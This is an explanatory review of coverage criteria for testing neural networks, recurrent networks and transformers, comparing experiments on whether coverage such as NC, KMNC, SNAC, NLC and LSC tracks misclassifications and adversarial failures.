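# Coverage and fault detection in recurrent and text models: what the experiments show

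## What do coverage and fault detection mean for a model that reads text?

Coverage is a measure from software testing. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's lines of code that a set of tests executes. A line that no test has run could contain any error, so engineers treat low coverage as a warning. Some safety-critical software must have full coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two criticality levels.

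A neural network has no lines of this kind. Its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, and nearly every input passes through nearly every part of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced counting neurons instead, and researchers have since proposed a dozen or so refinements, most of them for image classifiers. The hope behind all these measures is that a test suite (a set of inputs run on the model to find errors) will reveal more errors if it exercises more of the network's interior. Testing this on text models first requires deciding what to count inside the network and what to treat as an error.

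### From a sentence to a probability

A classifier might sort film reviews into positive and negative. Software first splits each review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list, called the token's embedding, is adjusted during training and captures some of the token's meaning. The numbers then pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

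The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and the model's prediction is "positive". (Scores computed from how evenly these probabilities spread are the main rival to coverage.)

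Somewhere between the embeddings and the last layer the model has to combine the words. A recurrent neural network does so in order, one word at a time. At each step it takes the current word together with a hidden state, a list of numbers left over from the previous step, and computes a new hidden state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the most widely used variant. It keeps a second list, the cell state $c$, as longer-term memory, and regulates it with gates whose values lie between 0 and 1. As Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, the step at word $t$ amounts to

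$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the new information, which the network computes from the word's embedding and the previous hidden state, $h_t$ is the new hidden state, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new word is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. In a review classifier that Huang and colleagues examined, "like", "horrible" and "fun" changed the hidden state more than "movie", "really" and "had" did. After the final word, ordinary layers turn the hidden state into class scores.

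A transformer processes all the tokens together. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, softmax turns the results into weights, and the token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(q,k,v) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)v$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. This is the attention mechanism. In "the food was not, whatever my cousin claims, good", the token "good" can draw on "not" directly, without the information having to survive the four words in between. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the model repeats the pair of operations, 12 times in Google's BERT and 32 times in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. BERT is an encoder, in which every token draws on every other. Decoders,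 the family to which chatbots belong, restrict each token to those before it and write text one token at a time, so that their final probabilities range over possible next tokens.

### Units, a rule and a share

A coverage criterion needs a list of units inside the network and a rule for when a test has exercised one. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, who tested coverage on transformers, write the general form as

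$$\text{coverage}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{\text{unit} \in U} \varphi\big(f(\text{unit}, D)\big)$$

where $f$ is the network, $D$ the test suite, $U$ the set of units and $\varphi$ the rule. For most criteria $\varphi$ gives 1 for an exercised unit and 0 for any other, and the formula is then simply the share of units exercised.

Neuron coverage (NC) counts an individual neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Coverage depends heavily on that threshold. With the same 5,000 correctly classified texts, Ren and colleagues measured 96.6% coverage of Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% at 0.75. Thresholds also don't carry over from one model to another. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 for the smallest of their four models and 50 for the largest because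 the typical size of the activations differed so much.

Ma and colleagues wanted finer units. They ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts that range into $k$ equal bins and counts the bins into which at least one test falls:

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\text{number of bins covered, over all neurons}}{k \times |N|}$$

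with $|N|$ the number of neurons. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5, activations of 3 and 3.5 fall into the same bin, and a further test at 7 brings the neuron to two bins out of five. When each test supplies one value per neuron, it can cover at most one bin in $k$, so a small suite scores low however well someone has chosen it.

Two more criteria from the same paper measure coverage outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts two units per neuron, one below $\text{low}_n$ and one above $\text{high}_n$, and divides the number reached by $2|N|$. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper units and divides the number reached by $|N|$. Both are zero on the training data by definition. Ma and colleagues call the training range the "major function region" and everything outside it the "corner-case region", and they expect defects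 in both.

Figures for these criteria are hard to compare across studies. On the standard test images for handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues report an NBC of 43.3% for a small network called LeNet-1. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.87% for a network of the same name on the same test set. The two groups used separately trained networks and their own code. A gap this large is a good reason to compare coverage only within one experiment.

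Neural coverage (NLC) departs from the pattern. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to treating neurons like lines of code, since a neuron below the threshold still influences the output and neurons in a layer rise and fall together. They take the whole layer as the unit. For each pair of neurons in a layer of $m$ neurons they compute the covariance, which measures how far two activations vary together over the suite; the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the spread of its values. The coverage of the layer is the average absolute entry in the resulting table,

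$$\text{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\text{cov}(n_i,n_j)|$$

and the coverage of the network is the sum over layers. No threshold is necessary, and no information disappears into bins.

The drawback is that NLC is no longer a share of anything and has no upper limit. On the same suite of 1,500 ordinary questions, Zhou and colleagues obtained about 2,400 for the attention layers of a small model and about 89 billion for those of a large one. NLC can also fall when a tester adds tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single neuron. Two tests with activations +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the value only when it rises, a version that Ren and colleagues label NLC+, but this makes the result depend on the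 order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, all four are kept and the result is 62.5. If the tests at ±10 come first, the later pair is dropped and the result is 100. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the order alone lowered the value by up to 10.42%. The objection seems sound when NLC is used to decide when to stop testing, and weaker when it is only used as a signal to maximise.

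All of these criteria pool activations and ignore their order, but a recurrent network passes a state from one word to the next. Researchers therefore designed separate criteria for recurrent networks. These count the states a test suite reaches, the transitions between those states, or patterns over several time steps.

### One neuron, many tokens

In the simplest image classifiers, each neuron has one activation per image, but in a text model it has one per token, so NC and KMNC need a rule for combining a sentence's activations into one value. The implementer chooses the rule, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a neuron's activations over a five-token sentence are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.26, the maximum is 0.9, and the value at the last token is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence covers the neuron under only one of these three rules, the maximum.

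Ren and colleagues average over all the tokens of the input. They argue that this reduces noise and works for every type of transformer, and they point out that averaging over positions in the picture is common in image testing. But as the five-token sentence shows, averaging weakens a strong reaction to a single word, and the effect grows with the length of the text. This could matter when the tests are sentences with one word altered, though attention also spreads the effect of the change to other tokens. Taking the maximum preserves the strong reaction but favours long texts, which have more chances to produce one.

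Zhou and colleagues first measure coverage at the last token of the user's query because their models are decoders, in which only that token can draw on the whole query. They then measure it at later tokens, as the answer forms, because the opening words of a harmful answer ("Sure, here's...") may be harmless. Scale is another reason to limit the measurements. The hidden states for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes in their experiment, and they left out KMNC, NBC and SNAC because finding each neuron's range over a large language model's training data would take too long.

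*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) avoids combining the tokens by giving each neuron a separate set of bins at each word position. It also counts the attention weights between pairs of positions as units, then uses a learned mask to leave out words and word pairs that matter little to the task. For BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens, the factors in the paper multiply out to about 1.3 million word-level neurons (the paper prints 0.1 million) and 2.4 million attention weights, before any division into bins. Moving a word just one position later in the sentence can therefore cover new units.

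Researchers have to decide what counts as a "neuron" in a transformer. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules and some intermediate results, but exclude queries, keys and values. Sekhon and colleagues count attention weights, which Ren and colleagues do not list. Two studies of "neuron-level coverage in BERT" may therefore measure different things.

### A network with four neurons

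A made-up example shows that coverage and the number of errors found need not rise together. A review classifier has four neurons, and a tester measures neuron coverage (NC) after adding each of three sentences.

| Sentence | Neurons above the threshold | Prediction | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | correct | 50% |
| B | 2 and 3 | correct | 75% |
| C | 1 and 2 | wrong | 75% |

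Sentence C is the only one that exposes an error, but it adds no coverage because A already covered both neurons that C activates. A tester who keeps only sentences that raise coverage would discard it. A fourth sentence that the model classifies correctly might activate neuron 4 and complete the coverage without revealing any problem. KMNC could separate C from A if neuron 1 were much more active on C, but finer bins make it easier to separate any two sentences, including two that the model classifies correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether real errors tend to resemble C.

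### Failures and faults

A failure is a single input on which the model's output is wrong. A fault is the shared cause of several failures. In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code, and correcting it removes all the failures it produced. Huang and colleagues use the terms this way when they describe debug testing as the search for as many failures as possible, so that developers can fix the defects behind them.

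Nobody can point to the faulty line of code in a neural network. If a review classifier gets "not bad at all", "not a dull minute" and "hardly a disappointment" wrong, all three failures may come from one fault, a poor grasp of negation, but this is a presumption. Researchers usually estimate faults by grouping failing inputs that are similar according to another model. The 100 failures in a test suite may come from 100 faults or from one. Many papers use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably. Ma and colleagues say that adversarial images reveal "defects", and Zhou and colleagues call abnormal behaviour after an attack a "fault", though both groups observed only failures.

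Studies have also counted quite different events as failures. The simplest is the natural misclassification, in which the model gives an unaltered text the wrong label. Somebody has to know the right label to recognise one, and labelling costs money.

Adversarial examples take less work to produce. An attack program starts from a text that the model classifies correctly and makes small changes until the prediction flips, on the assumption that the meaning, and so the right label, has stayed the same. In an illustration by Ren and colleagues, a model decides whether two questions are equivalent. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flips its correct answer of "not equivalent" to "equivalent". The prediction does not change when "How" becomes "Htow", so the result is a noise sample, which is useful as a control.

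A behavioural test specifies how a model should respond to a certain kind of change in the text. For example, replacing one person's name with another should not change the sentiment the model assigns to a review. CheckList, a toolkit by Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many such tests. A model fails a test when it doesn't respond as specified, and detecting this often requires no human label. Failure rates depend heavily on the kind of test. In experiments by Sekhon and colleagues, BERT failed 2.9% of the tests on contractions and 68% of those on terms for race.

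Chatbots have no fixed set of labels, so for them Zhou and colleagues count harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. This assumes the model had such training, but two of their four models did not. A harmful answer from one of those two is undesirable, but it doesn't go against anything the model learned. A result for one of these events is weak evidence about the others, since a criterion that reacts to odd spelling may well detect adversarial typos and miss the misreading of an ordinary sentence.

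### Measuring, generating, selecting

Testers use coverage in three ways, each with different requirements. The original use is to judge how thorough a test suite is, whether it is better than another suite, and when to stop adding tests. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could even choose between models by comparing the coverage that a test set reaches on each. For measuring a suite, coverage should never fall as tests are added, and it should have an upper limit, a requirement that NLC has trouble meeting.

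Coverage can also guide the generation of tests. A program alters existing inputs, keeps those that raise coverage and alters them again, which is expected to lead the search to parts of the network where errors occur. This use depends only on whether coverage rises or falls, and Kim and colleagues accept that NLC remains useful for it. *DeepXplore* had already taken a similar approach, with a setting for how much priority the generator gives to raising coverage. Its tests covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen ones. This result shows that a generator can raise coverage, but not whether covering more neurons reveals more failures.

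The remaining use of coverage is to select or order existing tests. Sekhon and colleagues begin with 1,500 CheckList tests and discard each one that adds no coverage to those before it, as would happen to sentence C. *DeepGini* (2019) addresses ordering, or test prioritization, which aims to have people label the inputs most likely to fail before the others. Once a suite has exercised every unit, all the remaining tests add zero coverage, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one over another. Ren and colleagues' 5,000 correctly classified texts were enough to exercise every unit in BERT at a threshold of 0.25.

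## How can an experiment tell whether coverage tracks failures?

If coverage tracks failures, test suites with higher coverage should contain more failures when the suites are otherwise alike. Keeping them alike is difficult because a researcher who puts more failing inputs into a suite usually also changes its size or how far its inputs depart from the training data, and either change can raise coverage by itself.

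Researchers encountered most of these problems in experiments on image classifiers. Experiments on text use the same basic designs and can go wrong in the same ways.

### Adding adversarial examples to a suite

Ma and colleagues tested their criteria, including KMNC, NBC and SNAC, by measuring the coverage of the ordinary test images, then generating the same number of adversarial examples and measuring the coverage of both sets together. Coverage rose, which they took as a sign that the criteria respond to defects.

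But the combined suite is twice the size of the original. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) controlled for size using ResNet-20, a network that sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. A suite of 5,000 photographs had a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. The experiment tested only one network and one criterion, but it shows that a rise in coverage after adding adversarial examples is not by itself evidence that coverage tracks failures.

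### Rank correlation and the size of the suite

A more informative design uses many suites. The researcher measures the coverage of each, counts its failures, and calculates how closely the two go together. Most studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the suites and ignores the distances between them. In an invented example with four suites:

| Suite | Coverage | Failures | Rank by coverage | Rank by failures |
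|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 61% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 64% | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 70% | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 90% | 20 | 4 | 4 |

When no two suites tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of suites and $d$ is the difference between a suite's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that both orders are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 that there is no consistent relation. Using ranks suits coverage because its scale means so little. If suite R had 85% coverage instead of 70%, nothing would change.

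Chen and colleagues call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate up to 0.7, strong up to 0.9 and extremely strong above that. Studies also report whether a correlation is statistically significant, which usually means that a value at least this far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no relation. A correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant with 60 suites but only 0.09 with 500, so a significant correlation can still be too weak to be useful.

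Coverage and failures can correlate perfectly just because some suites have more tests than others. Suppose one suite has 100 tests, 10 failures and 60% coverage, and another has 1,000 tests, 100 failures and 80% coverage. The larger suite has more failures and higher coverage, so $\rho$ is 1. Adding a third suite with 5,000 tests, 500 failures and 90% coverage would leave it at 1. But the failure rate is 10% in all three suites. Coverage and failures both rose because there were more tests, and a tester who picked inputs for their coverage would do no better than one who picked them at random. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving every suite the same number of tests.

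### What happened when the suites were the same size

Chen and colleagues did this for nine pairs of datasets and networks, with computations that ran for more than six months. For each attack and each suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), they built 500 suites that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then correlated the suites' coverage with their share of adversarial inputs. They counted every input that an attack had altered as adversarial, even if the model still got it right, but the correlations with the share of actual failures were almost the same.

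Besides the criteria that count neurons or bins, they tested surprise coverage. It gives each test a score that estimates how unusual its activations in one layer are compared with those of the training inputs. It then divides the range of scores into 1,000 sections, and coverage is the share of sections that the suite reaches. In the likelihood-based version, LSC, a test scores high when its activations are rare among training inputs of the class that the model predicts for it.

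The table gives some of the correlations for suites of 1,000 inputs. FGSM and C&W are two standard attacks on images.

| Model and task | Attack | KMNC | SNAC | LSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | C&W | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, photographs in 10 categories | FGSM | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20, photographs in 10 categories | C&W | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, photographs in 100 categories | C&W | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
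| Chauffeur, steering a car | blocked-out patches | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | altered audio | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Across the 29 combinations of model and attack, KMNC had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in one and a negative correlation in 13. SNAC did best among the criteria that count neurons, with a moderate or stronger positive correlation in five combinations and no significant correlation in 12. Sign-sign coverage, which checks whether a change of sign in one neuron affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer, was too slow for the full study. In a smaller test with 200 suites of 1,000 inputs, its correlation was −0.54.

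Chen and colleagues explain the poor results by citing Li and colleagues (2019), who observed that adversarial inputs lie scattered through the same regions as natural ones. Li and colleagues had already suggested, based on only two datasets, that searching directly for adversarial examples may reveal errors better than structural coverage does.

For Chauffeur, the share of patched images in the same suites had a correlation of −0.99 with KMNC and 0.81 with SNAC. A plausible reason is that the patches push activations above the training range, where they count towards SNAC but no longer towards KMNC. In that case, both criteria detect the patches reliably, and the correlations have opposite signs because the criteria count activations in different ranges.

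DeepSpeech is the only purely recurrent network in the study, and its results for criteria that count neurons are discouraging. Plain neuron coverage (NC) had a correlation of −0.79. The study did not include criteria designed for recurrent networks.

Chen and colleagues' positive finding was that LSC had a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine models, including DeepSpeech. LSC failed on the harder image collections, which have 100 or 1,000 categories. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower accuracy of those models, because LSC compares each test with training inputs of the class the model predicts, and these models often predict the wrong class.

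### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Adversarial examples are both failures and unusual inputs, so even with size held constant, coverage could change only because the inputs are unusual. LSC, for instance, is designed to measure how unusual an input is.

SNAC appeared to work better when the attack altered images more conspicuously. With ResNet-20, the correlation for SNAC was 0.72 under FGSM and between 0.06 and 0.14 under the other three standard attacks in the study. Those three are designed to keep the change to an image small, whereas FGSM only alters the image in whatever direction increases the model's error.

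Yuan and colleagues separated the effect of unusual inputs from the effect of errors more directly. They took 1,000 images from a test set of 10,000 and added adversarial perturbations that did not change the model's predictions. On ResNet50, the 10,000 ordinary test images did not raise SNAC above the level reached by the training data. The 1,000 images with harmless C&W perturbations raised it by 2.30 percentage points. A set of real C&W adversarial examples almost 50 times as large raised it by only 2.73 points, so most of the increase came from the perturbation rather than the wrong predictions.

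The result was different for PGD, another attack. Harmless PGD perturbations, which leave the prediction intact, added no SNAC, while real PGD examples made from the test images added 13 points. This looks better for SNAC, but the harmless perturbations may have been milder. A fair control would match the two groups for the size of the change as well as the number of images. Ren and colleagues use noise samples for a similar purpose on transformers.

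Another way to avoid the problem is to leave out altered inputs. When Chen and colleagues built suites from natural inputs only, the correlations almost disappeared. Of 61 combinations of model and criterion, 45 showed no significant correlation with the failure rate, 13 showed a weak positive one and three showed a negative one. No correlation reached 0.4, even for LSC.

This null result is less conclusive than it looks, because random suites of natural inputs hardly differ in their failure rates. ResNet-20 misclassifies 8.55% of its test photographs, so most random suites of 1,000 contain between 68 and 103 failures. More errors would not help much, although Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of natural errors. A model that is wrong 35% of the time would still have between about 320 and 380 failures in most suites. In the mixed suites, by contrast, the share of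 adversarial inputs could be anything from almost none to almost all. Researchers with labelled data could solve the problem by assembling natural suites of equal size with deliberately different failure rates.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, also used only natural images. They found no significant correlation between coverage and the rate of wrong predictions. They then clustered similar failures and counted each cluster as one fault. For each of 210 configurations (six pairs of datasets and networks, five suite sizes and seven coverage criteria), they drew 60 random suites and correlated coverage with the number of faults.

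They conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated. The individual correlations are mostly small and switch between positive and negative without any pattern. For SNAC on LeNet-1, a digit classifier, the correlation was −0.28 with suites of 100 images and 0.27 with suites of 200, and both values were statistically significant. About ten of the 210 tests should be significant by chance alone, so it would be a mistake to pick out a few encouraging results.

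Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with geometric diversity, which measures how widely a suite's images differ in features such as shape and colour, without running the model under test. On four of the models, diversity's correlation with faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every suite size. This is weak on Chen and colleagues' scale, but it was consistent, unlike the correlation for coverage. However, the same auxiliary network supplied the features for measuring diversity and for clustering the failures, which could favour diversity. They checked for a related problem, whether suites that cover more clusters of images in general also cover more faults, and found no sign of it.

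They also cite earlier work in which retraining models on inputs that raised coverage did not make them more robust to attacks. That result concerns a different benefit of coverage, since a test suite could reveal many failures and still be of little use for retraining.

### Thresholds and saturation

Most coverage criteria have a setting that the researcher chooses, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, Yuan and colleagues compared two test suites on an LSTM that classifies film reviews: 17,500 test reviews, and an equal number of texts made by shuffling the words of only 100 reviews. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each suite added to that of the training data.

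| Criterion and setting | Test reviews | Shuffled texts |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.191 | 1.001 |
| KMNC, 10 bins | 7.68 | 3.69 |
| KMNC, 100 bins | 1.92 | 2.99 |

The real reviews rank higher under two of the four settings, and the shuffled texts rank higher under the other two. A researcher who tried only one setting could report either result. Making ten times as many shuffled texts from the same 100 reviews raised KMNC with 100 bins from 2.99 to 5.31, so larger test sets raise coverage here too.

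LSC is just as sensitive. It needs an upper limit for its range of scores, which Chen and colleagues set at the highest score among all their test inputs. When they lowered the limit to exclude the top tenth of scores, the correlations for LeNet-5 fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08, and those for ResNet-20 fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. Presumably many adversarial inputs had scores above the new limit and no longer counted. The limit is meant to filter out irrelevant inputs, but there is no guidance on where to set it, so the positive finding for LSC depends on a value that testers would have to guess.

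An unsuitable threshold can also give every test suite full coverage, which leaves no differences in coverage to correlate with failures. Yuan and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 training data alone reaches 100% neuron coverage (NC) on a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2. Just below 100%, the ranking of suites depends on the few neurons that are hardest to activate, which may have nothing to do with errors.

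At the other extreme, coverage can rise with every test. One criterion in their comparison counts the distinct patterns formed by the most active neurons in each layer. With the ten most active neurons per layer, 10,000 photographs produced 10,000 patterns, and 100,000 variants of 100 photographs produced 100,000. Coverage then simply equals the number of tests, so it is worth checking that coverage varies between suites of the same size before interpreting a correlation.

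### Guided against unguided generation

Correlation studies use fixed test suites. Another kind of experiment uses coverage to guide the search for new tests and compares the result with a search that ignores coverage. This is closer to how testers would use coverage, and it avoids the question of what the coverage value means.

Yuan and colleagues began with 1,000 test images. Their program picked an image and tried up to 50 random changes, such as rotation or blurring, to find a version that raised coverage without altering the image beyond a set limit. It added each successful version to the pool for further changes and stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

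| Guided by | Images produced | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 4,730 | 47% |
| NC | 1,817 | 1,063 | 59% |
| SNAC | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 | 87% |

Whether NC helped depends on whether we measure the number of failures or the failure rate. The unguided search found more than four times as many failures, but a larger share of the images produced under NC were failures. SNAC had an even higher failure rate but is useless in practice because it yielded only eight images. The program produced no images with KMNC. NLC was ahead on both measures, and again on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, where 9,975 of 10,000 images were failures, compared with 6,448 without guidance.

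The comparison is not quite even. The unguided search accepted its first change to each image and had no limit on the size of that change. The missing limit should have made failures easier to produce, which makes NLC's lead more impressive. But the guided search could run the model up to 50 times for each image it kept. It may also have favoured the most heavily altered images within its limit, because larger changes are more likely to raise NLC. A second baseline that kept the most altered image, with the same limit and number of attempts, would show whether NLC contributes anything beyond favouring large changes.

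Guiding tests by coverage can also do harm. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs, and that neuron coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection. Counting failures alone would not reveal that the inputs had become less natural.

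### Should a suite with more failures have higher coverage?

All the experiments that compare suites rely on the assumption that a good criterion gives higher values to suites with more failures. Yuan and colleagues, who state this assumption explicitly, compared ordinary test images with adversarial examples made from the training images. They required the adversarial set to have higher coverage because it reveals more failures. NLC met this requirement. On ResNet50, its value rose by 1.0 with the test images, 2.4 with C&W examples and 22.9 with PGD examples. NC and KMNC did not meet the requirement, and KMNC did not increase for either attack.

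The adversarial sets were about five times as large as the test set, and a larger set can raise coverage by size alone. Yuan and colleagues also report results for PGD examples made from the test images, where the sets are much closer in size. NLC still added 8.6 there, so size does not explain its success.

Kim and colleagues reject the requirement in their review of January 2026. They argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A suite of only edge cases may fail constantly and still leave most of the model's ordinary behaviour untested. In conventional software, a single test that triggers an error covers less code than a thorough suite in which every test passes, and nobody concludes from this that statement coverage is defective.

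A test suite can cover more of a model than another suite and still produce fewer failures. Suppose a text classifier gets 600 of 1,000 film reviews wrong when they are full of double negatives, but only 80 of 1,000 wrong when the reviews are of every kind. The second suite probably exercises more of the model, so a coverage criterion that ranks it higher is correct, even though it has fewer failures.

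The example with the single test is weaker because it compares suites of very different sizes. The objection also affects some experiments more than others. Yuan and colleagues compared one kind of suite with another, so a difference in breadth could determine the result. Chen and colleagues tested whether coverage tends to track failures across hundreds of suites of equal size built by the same procedure. A few narrow suites with many failures would not refute that tendency. If the tendency is absent, coverage is a poor guide for finding failures.

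Kim and colleagues also keep some connection between coverage and errors. They write that the main purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that a suite can detect most of the faults that would otherwise emerge in use, and they recommend testing criteria against real or artificial faults. Counting faults instead of failures could narrow the disagreement. The 600 failures on double negatives may all come from one fault and the 80 others from 20. In that case, the broader suite reveals more faults, and both sides would want it to have higher coverage.

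Kim and colleagues used artificial faults to test another ranking that Yuan and colleagues had assumed, that ordinary test images should have higher coverage than images with harmless adversarial perturbations. They used a program to make 101 mutants, which are networks with deliberately introduced mistakes, and counted how many each suite could expose. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the perturbed ones 46. This near tie hardly shows that the perturbed images are better, but it does undermine the assumption that they must be worse. Kim and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also seem to have perturbed the whole test set rather than a sample of 1,000, in which case the result is weak evidence about a suite one-tenth the size.

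The two groups also disagree about diversity. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the 17,500 real film reviews were more diverse than any number of shuffled copies of 100 reviews, and so should have higher coverage. NLC was highest for the real reviews, at about 1,280, compared with 133 for the larger shuffled set and 11 for the smaller one. Only one of the other criteria and settings they tried on text produced the same order.

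Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on the point of view. Each shuffled review can give an LSTM a new sequence of hidden states, even though a human reader sees the same words. In experiments with images, they showed that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen photographs can produce nearly the same distribution of activations as the full test set, while copies of 100 similar photographs cannot. This shows that a set of noisy copies need not be much less diverse than the full test set, but it doesn't show that the copies can be more diverse. The order Yuan and colleagues assumed could therefore still be right in most cases.

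Alternatively, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing suites that contain one another. If the second suite consists of the first plus some additional tests, it is at least as strong, and researchers can measure how much each criterion rises. For a criterion like NC or KMNC, the rise alone is weak evidence, because adding tests that reveal no new faults can also cause one. It is more useful to compare two additions of the same size, one that reveals new faults and one that does not. Chen and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 adversarial and 5,000 ordinary photographs was close to this, although it used adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults.

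## Do coverage-guided tests find more adversarial examples in recurrent networks?

Coverage-guided searches in recurrent networks have usually found more adversarial examples than unguided ones, but the margin ranges from about 3% to almost fortyfold. The largest margins come from experiments where something other than coverage could have produced the difference. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers designed coverage criteria for recurrent networks and used them to search for adversarial examples. They worked mostly with speech and with images of handwritten digits, which a recurrent network reads one row of pixels at a time, so only some of their results concern text.

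### A grid of hidden states

An input leads a recurrent network through a series of hidden states, called a trace. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, found a way to count these states. They ran training data through Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech and recorded the hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, at every step. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduced each list to a few numbers. They then cut the range of each number into equal intervals. Three directions with ten intervals each give a grid of 1,000 cells. The training data visited 553 of them, and each visited cell counts as one abstract state. Basic state coverage is the share of these states that the tests visit as well:

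$$\text{BSCov} = \frac{|S_{\text{test}} \cap S_{\text{train}}|}{|S_{\text{train}}|}$$

A year later, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues) used five criteria. Basic state coverage is the share of the cells visited in training that the tests also visit, and basic transition coverage is the same share for moves between cells. Two weighted versions, one for states and one for moves, give more credit for those that were frequent in training. State boundary coverage counts cells that training never visited but that lie within a few grid steps of cells it did visit. Suppose training visited cells A, B, C and D, and a test moves from A to B and then to E. The test covers two of the four states. E doesn't add to state coverage because training never visited it, but it counts towards boundary coverage if it is close enough to a visited cell.

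In the first experiments, Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 variants by changing the volume, pitch, speed or background noise. Variants with more transcription errors tended to share fewer states with their originals. They describe this as a strong correlation but show it only as a plot. They do report coefficients for a similar comparison in the DeepStellar experiments. With the best grid, the rank correlation between shared states and differences in the transcript was −0.62, which is moderate on the scale Chen and colleagues use. Heavy distortion could explain this correlation, since it both changes a recording's path through the network and makes the recording harder to transcribe. A variant that shares few states with its original may also add nothing to a suite's coverage, because other tests may already have visited the states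 it reaches.

Du and colleagues also ran a guided search for 12 hours. State coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest. They did not run an unguided search for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the guidance helps find errors.

### What adversarial inputs do to state coverage

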